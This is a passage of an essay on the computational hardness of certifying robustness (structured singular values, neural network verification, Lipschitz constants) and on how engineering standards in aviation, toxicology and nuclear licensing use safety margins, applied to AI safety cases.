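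Separate sources of uncertainty act in separate places, so Δ is zero outside a series of blocks along its diagonal. A block may be a single unknown number, one unknown number repeated several times, or a full matrix of unknown entries. The structured singular value μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ of this form that makes I − MΔ singular, or zero if no such Δ exists. A machine with μ = 0.5 tolerates every disturbance smaller than 2.

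Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of µ Calculation* (1994) that computing μ exactly is NP-hard when some or all of the unknown numbers are real. Engineers therefore compute an upper bound on μ, so their estimate of how much disturbance the machine tolerates may be too low but never too high. The simplest upper bound is the norm of M, the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. If the product of the norms of M and Δ is less than 1, every signal comes back weaker than it left, so none returns unchanged.

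The norm of M ignores the block structure. To use it, engineers choose an invertible matrix D that commutes with every allowed Δ, so that DΔ = ΔD. Then

I − DMD⁻¹Δ = D(I − MΔ)D⁻¹,

and one side is singular exactly when the other is. Replacing M by DMD⁻¹ therefore leaves μ unchanged, but it can lower the norm. The lowest norm that any such D achieves is the scaling bound, and semidefinite programming finds it quickly.

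Treil's *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound* gives a small example. Let M have the rows (1, R) and (0, 1), and let Δ have two separate unknown numbers, δ₁ and δ₂, on its diagonal. The determinant of I − MΔ is (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), so the machine tolerates every disturbance smaller than 1. If R is 100, the norm of M is about 100, so it certifies only disturbances below 0.01. A scaling that divides the entry R by 10,000 lowers the norm to about 1.005 and certifies disturbances up to 0.995.

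### Real uncertainties: no factor at all

Masses, stiffnesses and friction coefficients are real numbers. For uncertainties in such quantities, *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* (Fu, 1997) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether μ is zero, that is, whether the machine tolerates disturbances of every size.

This rules out every approximation factor. Suppose a fast method returned an upper bound that was never more than K times μ. The bound would be zero exactly when μ is zero, so the method would decide whether μ is zero. This holds for any K, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Earlier work by Toker had ruled out only factors that grow more slowly than the size of the matrix.

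The argument may look like a trick that depends on zero being a special value, but Fu's proof shows that the difficulty is real. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₃ or not x₆ or x₈". Fu treats each variable as a real number, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds a polynomial f from two kinds of term:

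- For each variable x, the term x²(x − 1)² is zero only if x is 0 or 1.
- For each clause, let y count its true parts, so that y = x₃ + (1 − x₆) + x₈ in the example. The term (1 − y)²(1 − y/2)²(1 − y/3)² is zero if y is 1, 2 or 3, and it equals 1 if y is 0.

No term is negative, so f is zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. Fu constructs, in polynomial time, a matrix M for which the determinant of I − ΔM equals f, up to a constant. The diagonal of Δ holds the variables, each repeated many times. A disturbance that destabilises this machine is therefore a satisfying assignment of the formula.

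Fu sets aside formulas that the all-false assignment satisfies, since these are easy to spot. Every satisfying assignment of the remaining formulas contains at least one 1 and nothing larger, so the disturbance has size 1. Fu does not say so, but it follows that μ for these machines is always either 1, when the machine fails at a disturbance of size 1, or 0, when it tolerates disturbances of every size.

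Suppose a standard requires tolerance of disturbances up to size 1. Unless P equals NP, any sound polynomial-time method must reject some machines that no disturbance can destabilise, so no amount of extra sturdiness guarantees approval. Allowing an additive error doesn't help either, because any method that estimated μ to within less than 0.5 could distinguish 0 from 1.

The question behind Fu's theorem is still a standard example of a hard problem. As the unknown numbers vary, I − ΔM ranges over an affine subspace of matrices. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (Noferini and Poloni, 2026) lists deciding whether such a subspace contains a singular matrix as a provably hard problem.

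### Complex uncertainties: the type of block matters

Engineers also leave some dynamics out of their models, such as small delays and high-frequency vibrations. These change both the strength and the timing of a signal, so engineers represent them by complex numbers. The scaling bound is much closer to μ in this case. John Doyle proved that the bound is exact for up to three blocks if none repeats. With more blocks, the ratio between the bound and μ stayed small in every numerical experiment, and researchers conjectured that it never exceeded some constant, perhaps 2.

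Treil disproved the conjecture with a sequence of ever larger matrices for which the ratio grows without limit. The construction starts with an integral operator on a smooth closed curve. The operator's μ is 1 whatever the curve's shape, but its scaling bound is large if a long stretch of the curve fits into a small disc, as when the curve folds back and forth many times. Cutting the curve into short arcs turns the operator into an ordinary matrix whose μ is at most about 10, but whose scaling bound can be made arbitrarily large by folding the curve more.

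These matrices are extreme. With the constants in Treil's proof, the operator's scaling bound is guaranteed to exceed 2 only if the curve's length inside some disc is about 89 times the disc's radius. The theorem also doesn't show how fast the ratio grows with the number of blocks. Alexandre Megretski had already proved that the ratio is at most a constant times that number, and Treil suspected that it grows more like the number's logarithm.

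Treil's theorem is also narrower than Fu's. It covers only the scaling bound, so some other fast method might still approximate complex μ to within a constant factor.

*Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value Versus Diagonal Scaling* (Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst, 2014) states that the gap has no bound in general, even when the number of blocks of each type is fixed. This seems to contradict Megretski's theorem, which limits the ratio for four blocks to at most four times a constant. The results probably differ because Megretski's theorem, as Treil reports it, covers unknown numbers that each appear once, while the structures in the 2014 paper may repeat a number.

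A case with only two unknown numbers, each repeated three times, shows how much repetition matters. Let A have the rows (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and let B have the rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Let M be the 6-by-6 matrix with A twice in its upper half and B twice in its lower half. The determinant of I − MΔ is then the determinant of I − δ₁A − δ₂B, which works out as

1 + δ₁δ₂ − δ₁δ₂ = 1.

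It is never zero, so no disturbance of any size destabilises the machine, and μ is zero.

The scaling bound, however, is at least 1. D consists of two invertible 3-by-3 blocks D₁ and D₂, and DMD⁻¹ contains the blocks D₁AD₂⁻¹ and D₂BD₁⁻¹. Their product, D₁ABD₁⁻¹, has the same eigenvalues as AB, including 1, so the two blocks can't both have a norm below 1, whatever D is. The method therefore certifies disturbances only up to size 1 at most, although the machine tolerates disturbances of any size.

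Ball and colleagues also prove that the scaling bound is exact for a much wider class of disturbances, including quantities that vary over time and dynamics that the engineer left out of the model. The bound is therefore no more cautious than necessary for an engineer who wants protection against that whole class. For a narrower class, it can still be too cautious, as it is for the two fixed numbers in the example.

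The bound is also exact for some larger structures, as Troeng (2020) shows in *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds*. The results so far depend on the type of block.

| Uncertainty | What mathematicians have proved |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 complex blocks, none repeated | The scaling bound is exact |
| Up to 5 full complex blocks, M real | The scaling bound is exact, but it can fail at 6 |
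| Any number of complex blocks, M without negative entries | The scaling bound is exact |
| n complex numbers, none repeated | The ratio is at most a constant times n, and it has no limit as n grows |
| Complex numbers, some repeated | The ratio can be infinite even with 2 blocks |
| Real numbers, some repeated | No polynomial-time method has any factor unless P = NP |

A safety case that quotes a factor for μ therefore has to say which kinds of block the machine has.

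### Neural networks: the factor must grow with the network

Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the radius within which a network's label can't change to a guaranteed factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is stronger than ruling out a constant factor, because ln n grows with n. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, though the theorem describes the trend for large n, not any particular size.

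The proof uses the set cover problem. Suppose planners want to open as few ambulance stations as possible while reaching every village. The corresponding network has one input for each possible station and one hidden unit for each village. All inputs start at 0, and choosing a station means changing its input to 1, which is an alteration of size 1. A village's hidden unit turns on if at least one chosen station reaches that village, and the output becomes positive only when every hidden unit is on. The smallest total alteration that makes the output positive therefore equals the smallest number of stations that can reach every village.

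An attacker could also try switching many stations partly on. Weng and colleagues prevent this by adding units that respond to an input only when it is nearly 1. A method that approximated the network's true radius would then also approximate the smallest number of stations, within almost the same factor. Earlier theorems had shown that approximating that number within a factor below (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard.

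The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, offers another way to certify a radius, but it is even harder to approximate. If the score for the correct label leads by 0.5, and that lead changes by at most 5 per unit of input change, no alteration smaller than 0.1 can change the label. A method that overestimates the constant tenfold certifies a radius of only 0.01.

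*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) shows that approximating the local Lipschitz constant is as hard as approximating the size of a graph's largest independent set, the largest group of nodes with no links between them. The proof uses a network with one input and one ReLU unit for each node. A unit turns on only when its own node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all linked nodes are close to −1, so the units for two linked nodes can't both be on. Each active unit adds 1 to the slope of the output, so the steepest possible slope, which is the Lipschitz constant, equals the size of the largest independent set.

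From this they concluded that no polynomial-time method achieves a factor of d<sup>1−c</sup> for any positive c, where d is the size of the network's description. If d is 10,000 and c is 0.1, the factor is about 4,000. An estimate too low by this factor would put a radius of 0.1 at 0.000025.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) has a result closer to Fu's. Approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard, even with only two layers. If a safety case measured harm by the output of such a network, no polynomial-time search could guarantee a factor like 2/π for every network unless P = NP. Testers could still report the worst case they found, but they could not use it to calculate an upper limit on the harm.

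### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of these results require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>εn</sup> time for some fixed positive ε.

The hypothesis is false, because algorithms released by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 solve 3-SAT in time 2<sup>O(n log log n/√log n)</sup>. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences. The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is still far from polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. Fu's theorem and Weng and colleagues' main theorem assume only that P and NP differ, so both still hold, as does the result on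 a network's largest output.

Weng and colleagues did rely on the hypothesis for a corollary that even an algorithm with running time 2<sup>o(n<sup>c</sup>)</sup>, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, could not achieve the logarithmic factor. That corollary is no longer supported, but a similar statement can probably be recovered. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2<sup>L<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> for any positive ε. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many older bounds, including some on approximation, still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. Since the corollary never specified c, a slightly smaller c would probably be enough, although this is an inference.

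The theorem on Lipschitz constants also needs a different basis. Froese and colleagues list it among the results showing that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three layers, so the most relevant claim here doesn't need the hypothesis. The result for the much larger factor of d<sup>1−c</sup> probably holds without it too. The construction with independent sets doesn't use the hypothesis, and Jordan and Dimakis, in their appendix, call the difficulty of approximating independent sets a classical result without mentioning the hypothesis.

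The refutation has little effect on verification in practice. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation implies faster algorithms for independent set and for a form of set cover, the kinds of problem behind both network results, but these algorithms still take more than polynomial time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, a number far larger than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

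A safety case that relies on a sound certificate never depended on the hypothesis, because the certificate is valid whatever the complexity of 3-SAT. A developer's argument that no better method could exist did depend on it, and in most cases such an argument still rests on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

### A claimed trilemma for certifying alignment

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims more broadly that no certification procedure can be sound, complete and polynomial-time all at once for an AI system that must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, though any two of the three are possible.

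The trilemma has little bearing on approximate guarantees because it requires exact completeness, meaning the procedure must certify every aligned system, including one that only just qualifies. A procedure with a proved factor of 1.5 fails this requirement, but so does one that certifies nothing. Both count equally as failures under the trilemma, even though a known factor measures the difference between them.

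Agarwal's case rests on two theorems. The first combines the NP-hardness of network verification with Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-hardness part applies to language models with fixed context windows and finite precision. Verification is NP-hard in general, but not for every property, although the paper suggests that it is. For example, it takes one run to check whether a network gives a positive output on the all-zero input.

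The second theorem treats the verifier as able only to query the system, although the paper's definition gives it the whole system as input. According to the theorem, a polynomial-time procedure can look at only finitely many inputs, so it must give the same verdict on two systems that agree on those inputs but differ elsewhere. But a verifier that reads the weights can reason about infinitely many inputs in one computation. For example, it can bound a network's output over a whole region. The matrix cube certificate similarly covers a continuum of deviations.

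In the paper's main example, a system outputs 1 when its input x is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal observes that queries outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But a verifier that can read θ can check directly whether it is at most 0.05. Even a verifier limited to queries can try x = 0.05, where the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. That single query gives the right verdict for every system except the one with θ = 0.05.

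Agarwal also proves that a sound verifier with n queries must wrongly refuse a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide. The proof sets the line between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries, whereas a regulator would normally publish the standard first.

An experiment in the paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or more over a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that tracks only a lowest and highest value for each unit, certified up to 49 per cent of the square. For the whole square, it could prove only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts. But 32 units divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each of them, so an exact check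 would be quick. The gap shows how loose interval bounds are, but it is weak evidence of what other fast methods could do.

### Systems that are easier than the worst case

All the hardness theorems concern the worst case. They show that every fast method does badly on some system, and the systems in the proofs are built to encode puzzles about clauses, villages or graphs. Practical algorithms exist for many NP-hard problems. Braatz and colleagues stress that NP-hardness is a property of a problem as a whole, and they expected a combination of known techniques to approximate μ well for typical machines. Fu recommends concentrating on small or medium-sized problems, exploiting their structure, or choosing a different measure of robustness.

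Jordan and Dimakis responded to their own theorem by writing a program that computes Lipschitz constants exactly. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but users can stop it at any point and still get a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to work for the largest image classifiers. For a network it can handle, a regulator gets a bound with a measured gap and doesn't need a factor that holds for all networks.

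However, good experience with typical systems can't replace a proof. Numerical experiments suggested that the scaling bound was always within a factor of 2 of complex μ, but Treil found exceptions. A regulator who had treated that 2 as a theorem might have declared some safe machines provably unsafe, though the passes would all have been correct.

Developers can also build systems that are easy to check. Computing μ is easy when M has rank 1, and Troeng notes that the scaling bound is exact when M has no negative entries. For neural networks, the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues explain that a network with n units in each hidden layer, ℓ layers and d inputs has at most about n<sup>(ℓ−1)d</sup> linear regions. A controller with three sensor readings and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most about a million regions, which a computer can check one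 by one. If the input is instead an image of 784 pixels, the bound is 100<sup>784</sup>.

Another option is an input-convex network, whose output between any two inputs never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly in polynomial time for these networks. A regulator could ask a developer to choose such a network, but can't expect anyone to invent a fast verifier that is accurate to within a constant factor for every network the developer might train.

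Input-convexity restricts what the system can do, because the inputs that the network scores below a given threshold always form a single convex region. If a low score means "safe to proceed", the network can't approve two separate groups of situations and reject the ones in between. A developer whose task requires this must use a network that is harder to verify.

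## The view from engineering standards: uncertainty is covered by a margin fixed in advance

Safety regulators used numerical factors long before anyone proposed safety cases for AI. An airliner's structure must carry 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service, and the permitted intake of a food additive is normally at most a hundredth of the dose that left laboratory animals unharmed. Such factors create a safety margin, which is the extra distance a rule requires from a limit to cover uncertainty.

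A safety margin differs from an approximation factor. The π/2 in the matrix cube theorem is a proved bound on the error of a computation. The 1.5 for airliners is a chosen number that makes the requirement stricter for every manufacturer, and nobody has proved that it is enough. Still, the practice suggests a condition for accepting approximate guarantees: a rule would have to set a margin in advance and name the uncertainties it covers, including any approximation error on the unsafe side. This is an inference, because the standards do not discuss approximation factors.

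### A factor of 1.5 on aircraft loads

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines an airliner's limit load as the heaviest load that engineers expect it to meet in service, and normally sets the ultimate load at 1.5 times that. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. The section on this factor was still in the Code's *Airworthiness Standards* in July 2026.

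The safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft began as an opinion. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978) traces it to the US Army Air Corps, which usually assumed a factor of 2 in the 1920s. Around 1930, test flights with a PW-9 fighter showed that the loads on its tail reached about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should be raised. Another assumed 1.5 and found that the same measurements supported the existing design loads. The highest load on the whole aircraft would have suggested a factor of only 1.33. Muller and Schmid conclude that the data could not statistically establish either 2 or 1.5. Opinion moved towards 1.5 because aircraft regularly flew at two-thirds of their design load without damage, and the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement in 1934.

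Engineers have disagreed about what the factor covers. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen write in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that it covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover weak materials, manufacturing mistakes or errors in the structural analysis. But Muller and Schmid quote a 1939 explanation that includes "inaccuracies in stress analysis" among the reasons for the factor.

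Zipay and colleagues argue that the factor is older than computer modelling, so no part of it can be meant to correct a computer model's errors. This is not very convincing, since engineers made errors in hand calculations too. The accidents they cite are a better argument, because they show that aircraft sometimes need the margin for its main purpose, which is to carry loads beyond the design limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in turbulence over Japan, in a gust well beyond that limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, at up to five times the force of gravity, and survived. If an analysis overstates a wing's strength by 20 per cent, a wing that should carry 1.5 times the limit load will fail at 1.25 times, leaving less margin for a gust.

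A large safety factor doesn't replace other evidence. The regulations accept structural analysis only for types of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. Zipay and colleagues found that some spacecraft engineers were using a safety factor of 2 as a reason not to test parts at all, and rejected the practice because no factor makes up for a misunderstood load or a brittle material.

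### A factor of two in flight control

An automatic flight control system measures an aircraft's motion and moves the control surfaces in response. The gain is the strength of that response. If the gain is too high, the system overcorrects and the aircraft starts to oscillate. If it is too low, an aircraft that relies on the system for stability may become unstable. The gain margin is the amount by which the gain can change before either happens.

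The US military specification MIL-F-9490D generally required a margin of 6 decibels at medium frequencies, which means that the system had to stay stable if its gain doubled or halved. Boeing's *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975) names the uncertainties behind this number:

- errors in the mathematical model and its data
- changes in the aircraft caused by its environment, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear or minor failures
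- mistakes made during maintenance

Here the margin explicitly covers modelling errors, which Zipay and colleagues exclude from the factor on loads. It also varies with the size of those errors. At normal operating speeds, the requirement was 4.5 decibels (a factor of about 1.7) for slow motions and 8 decibels (about 2.5) for fast vibrations of the airframe, because models and tests are less accurate at high frequencies. With the aircraft at rest, the system needed 6 decibels when new but only 4.5 after wear tests, because some of the wear that the margin had to cover had already happened.

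The evidence for these values was again experience. Boeing says they are in the range "used in previous successful procurements", and mentions another recommendation of 12 decibels, a factor of four. With the Air Force's approval, a manufacturer could instead calculate its own margins from the errors it expected, but these had to be at least half the standard values. Half of 6 decibels is 3, which still lets the gain rise by a factor of 1.41. Better analysis could therefore reduce the margin but not remove it. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) closed the specification to new designs and referred them to an industry standard, SAE AS94900.

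### A factor of 100 for food additives

Toxicologists can't ethically test how much of a chemical harms people, so they find the highest dose at which animals show no observable harm and divide it by 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this factor in 1954, and an international expert committee endorsed it in 1957. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) describes the number as arbitrary.

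The 1957 committee meant the factor to cover differences between species, variation and illness among people, uncertainty about how much people eat, and possible combined effects of several additives. By the early 1980s, toxicologists had divided it into a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people, with no part left for combined effects.

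Toxicologists later split each 10 again. The first became a 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react. If data show that people process a chemical exactly as the test animals do, the 4 becomes 1 and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. If the same dose exposes people to eight times as much of the chemical as it does the animals, the 4 becomes 8 and the overall factor rises to 200. *Safety factors to be considered*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, sets the factor for food additives at 100 unless someone submits evidence that justifies a different one.

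### Tenfold bands for safety functions

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when a worker opens its guard. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the level determines how much a function must reduce risk and how rigorously engineers must develop it. For a function that acts only occasionally, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed.

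| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that act frequently or continuously have similar tenfold bands for dangerous failures per hour.

The factor of ten here is the width of each level on a scale of round numbers that the standard's committee chose, not a margin. An engineer doesn't need to know whether a function fails 2 times or 8 times in 10,000, because both belong to level 3. But near the boundary between levels, even a small underestimate can put a function in the wrong level. Suppose a method gives a failure probability of 8 in 10,000 and is proved to be off by at most a factor of 1.5. If the method can only overestimate, the function belongs to level 3 or better. If it can only underestimate, the true probability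 may be as high as 12 in 10,000, so the engineer can claim only level 2.

### Nuclear licensing: from cautious models to stated uncertainty

Nuclear power offers a clear example of a regulator dealing with a cautious calculation. If a large cooling pipe breaks in a reactor, the water around the fuel escapes, and emergency pumps must replace it before the cladding, the metal tubing that holds the fuel, gets too hot. US rules limit the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C).

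From 1974, a set of rules called Appendix K prescribed how to calculate the temperature and oxidation of the fuel's cladding after a pipe broke. For example, analysts had to assume that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that radioactive decay would then heat the fuel 1.2 times as much as a standard curve predicted. Each assumption made the result more pessimistic. According to *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, the rules were meant to produce a conservative upper bound, but nobody had quantified how conservative the bound was.

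A plant passed if its calculated peak was 1,190 °C, though the real peak might have been 1,150 °C or 800 °C. Appendix K thus resembled a certified radius that is off by an unknown factor, except that its bound rested on engineering judgement rather than a theorem.

Years of experiments then showed how emergency cooling works, and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the restrictions were too stringent and limited plant operation unnecessarily. In 1983, the staff proposed to accept revised methods of analysis as conforming to Appendix K while it prepared a new rule. That rule, the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988), allowed alternative methods, and the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) gave guidance on using them.

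Under the new option, a plant's owner can use a best-estimate model, which aims to predict what would really happen, but must also quantify the uncertainty in the prediction, as Boyack, Duffey and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the owner to compare the model with experimental data, assess uncertainties in both the method and its inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits.

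Analysts usually take this phrase to mean the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes stay below the limit. A simple way to meet it is to run the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their estimated distributions each time, and take the highest temperature.

The number of runs is chosen so that at least one is likely to reach the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible outcomes stay below. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of staying below it, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. For 59 runs this is 4.8 per cent, which leaves a 95.2 per cent chance that at least one run reaches or exceeds the 95th percentile. The plant therefore meets the criterion if the highest of the 59 results is below 1,204 °C. With 58 runs, the chance that none reaches the 95th percentile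 would be 5.1 per cent, which is slightly too high.

The 95/95 criterion is a weaker claim than a matrix cube certificate, which covers every combination of deviations in the box. It allows up to 5 per cent of outcomes to exceed the limit, and a 5 per cent chance that the analysts' sample is misleading. It also depends on the distributions the analysts chose for the inputs. But the regulator learns roughly how hot the cladding would get, which Appendix K could not show.

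The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't abolish the older method, and most evaluations still relied on it around 2000. At about that time, the Commission reconsidered the assumption of 102 per cent power. Better instruments had reduced the error in measuring a reactor's power, so owners asked for a smaller allowance. In September 1999 the Commission let one plant raise its power by 1 per cent.

### What aviation requires of a formal method

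Civil aviation also has a standard for mathematical proofs about software, DO-333, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It supplements DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and lets manufacturers use formal analysis as evidence in place of some reviews and tests.

A method qualifies only if it is sound, but it need not be complete. False alarms count as a usability problem, not a soundness problem. A method may return "don't know", but the manufacturer then has to verify the property another way. The manufacturer must also justify the choice of method and the assumptions behind each analysis.

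DO-333 doesn't limit how loose a sound method may be, so a design can pass without anyone knowing the factor by which the method is off, as with the certified radius. If the certificate falls short because the method is loose, the manufacturer has to find other evidence or change the design.

The soundness requirement would also rule out multiplying a certified radius by its factor. It would let testers convert the worst harm they found into an upper limit, provided the manufacturer justified the proof of the factor and its conditions as part of the analysis. These applications to AI are inferences from what DO-333 requires.

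### Whether slack can count as margin

Suppose a rule requires a machine to tolerate 1.5 times the deviations that engineers expect, and the developer's method may understate the machine's tolerance by a factor of up to 1.57. A certificate for only the expected deviations would not show that the machine meets the rule, because the method may have understated the tolerance by less than 1.5, or not at all.

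The argument fails because 1.57 is only the largest factor by which the method can be off, and the method can also be exact. If we remove the second uncertain quantity from the earlier two-by-two example, the matrix has 1 + u₁ and 1 − u₁ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the requirement holds up to a deviation of exactly 1. The certificate also reaches 1, with the identity matrix as its single allowance. The proved factor for this rank is still 1.57, even though there is no slack in this case.

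If engineers expect deviations of up to 0.8, the rule requires a tolerance of 1.2. A machine whose certified and true limits are both 1 falls short, with a margin of only 1.25. A developer who counted the slack would point out that the true limit may be 1.57, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether it is above 1.

Martin and colleagues criticise a similar argument in toxicology. Scientific committees of the European Commission reasoned that the conservative assumptions behind safe doses make harmful effects from mixtures unlikely. But when the toxicologist Andrew Renwick worked out tentative factors from the data on a few substances, they ranged from 1.2 to 7,500. The standard factor of 100 is much larger than necessary for some substances and far too small for others, so nobody can assume that a given chemical has any margin left over for mixtures.

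A developer can still benefit from slack by proving that a particular system has it. If a slower method certifies a tolerance of 1.2, the machine passes because of the new certificate. Nuclear regulation works similarly. Owners couldn't guess how conservative Appendix K was and subtract that amount from their results, but they could replace the calculation with a realistic one and quantify its uncertainty. They could also reduce the 2 per cent allowance on power once their instruments measured power more accurately.

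NASA made a comparable trade when it accepted a factor of 1.4 for spacecraft structures. Zipay and colleagues report that its programmes added safeguards against excessive loads, such as updating a vehicle's software on the day of launch. They also use a simple model to show how a lower factor increases the risk. If loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the limit load is three standard deviations above zero, about 3 loads in a million exceed 1.5 times the limit and about 13 in a million exceed 1.4 times the limit. The safeguards have to make up for that difference by keeping loads down.

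The reverse question is whether a margin may cover a computational error on the unsafe side, as in a bi-criteria bound. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank must keep 10 litres in reserve for headwinds and detours, so its plan may use at most 40. A planning method that can overrun its budget by 10 per cent may return a plan that needs 44 litres. The car still arrives on a normal day, but the overrun leaves only 6 litres for headwinds and detours.

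The simplest remedy is again to tighten the budget beforehand, here to 36.4 litres, which keeps the reserve intact. If that isn't possible, the rule needs either a separate allowance for computational error or a margin that explicitly includes errors of analysis, as the 6-decibel margin does. A one-sided bound needs neither, because its error never uses any of the margin.

### The missing record of failures

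Critics can object that these factors work because industries have long records of accidents, tests and successful operation, and that AI has no comparable record. Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify products for the EU market, still lack an accepted, concrete and systematic way to assess AI, though they have one for traditional software. Locherer and colleagues also point out that AI components often lack a specification of which output should follow from each input. Without one, it is hard to say what limit a margin should be measured from.

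The history of the standards weakens this objection somewhat. The aircraft factor was an opinion that neither side could support statistically, and the factor of 100 was arbitrary. Much of the evidence for them came later, from decades of use, so a regulator doesn't need a complete record of failures before choosing a first number.

But the Air Corps did have aircraft that regularly flew at two-thirds of their design load and came back undamaged. AI systems, unlike aircraft flying through gusts, also face attackers who study them for weaknesses, and developers replace their models so often that experience with one may be little guide to the next. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers to leave a safety margin, but nobody yet has a record like aviation's to justify its size.

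The lack of a record matters much less for the approximation itself. Fifty years of use would make a proof that a network keeps its label for every alteration up to 0.10 more reliable only by exposing mistakes in the proof or the software. Deciding whether 0.10 is the right requirement does take experience, but an exact method would need that experience too. The lack of a record is therefore a reason to doubt the size of a margin for AI, but not to prefer exact certificates to sound approximate ones.

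Regulators can also start collecting the missing evidence. Locherer and colleagues recommend indicators that check during operation whether the claims in a safety case still hold. For example, an indicator might raise an alarm when a system that detects people misses someone in more than five successive images. A regulator could set a cautious margin by judgement, require such monitoring, and revise the margin as the results come in. The nuclear rules took 14 years of research to move from Appendix K to best estimates, even though the physics of boiling water stayed the same throughout.

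## The view that wrong assumptions matter more than computational slack

A verifier might prove that a network reading road signs gives the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.10. If a vandal then puts a black sticker on a stop sign, a few pixels change by 0.8 and the car may drive straight on. The proof is still correct, but an exact method would have done no better than one that is off by a factor of 1.5, because the requirement covered only small changes to each pixel.

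Critics of formal guarantees think that wrong assumptions matter far more than computational slack. Bloomfield and Rushby base their argument on aviation. They divide safety engineering into eight steps, of which verification is the seventh, and find that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure at that step. The industry achieves this mainly with code reviews, static analysis and testing, and uses very little formal proof. Failures come instead from the fifth step, which checks that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, the requirements did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor.

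This record shows that aviation verifies its software well enough, not that verification is unimportant. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that verifying AI is difficult because engineers don't understand in detail how a trained network works.

### Estimates and guarantees

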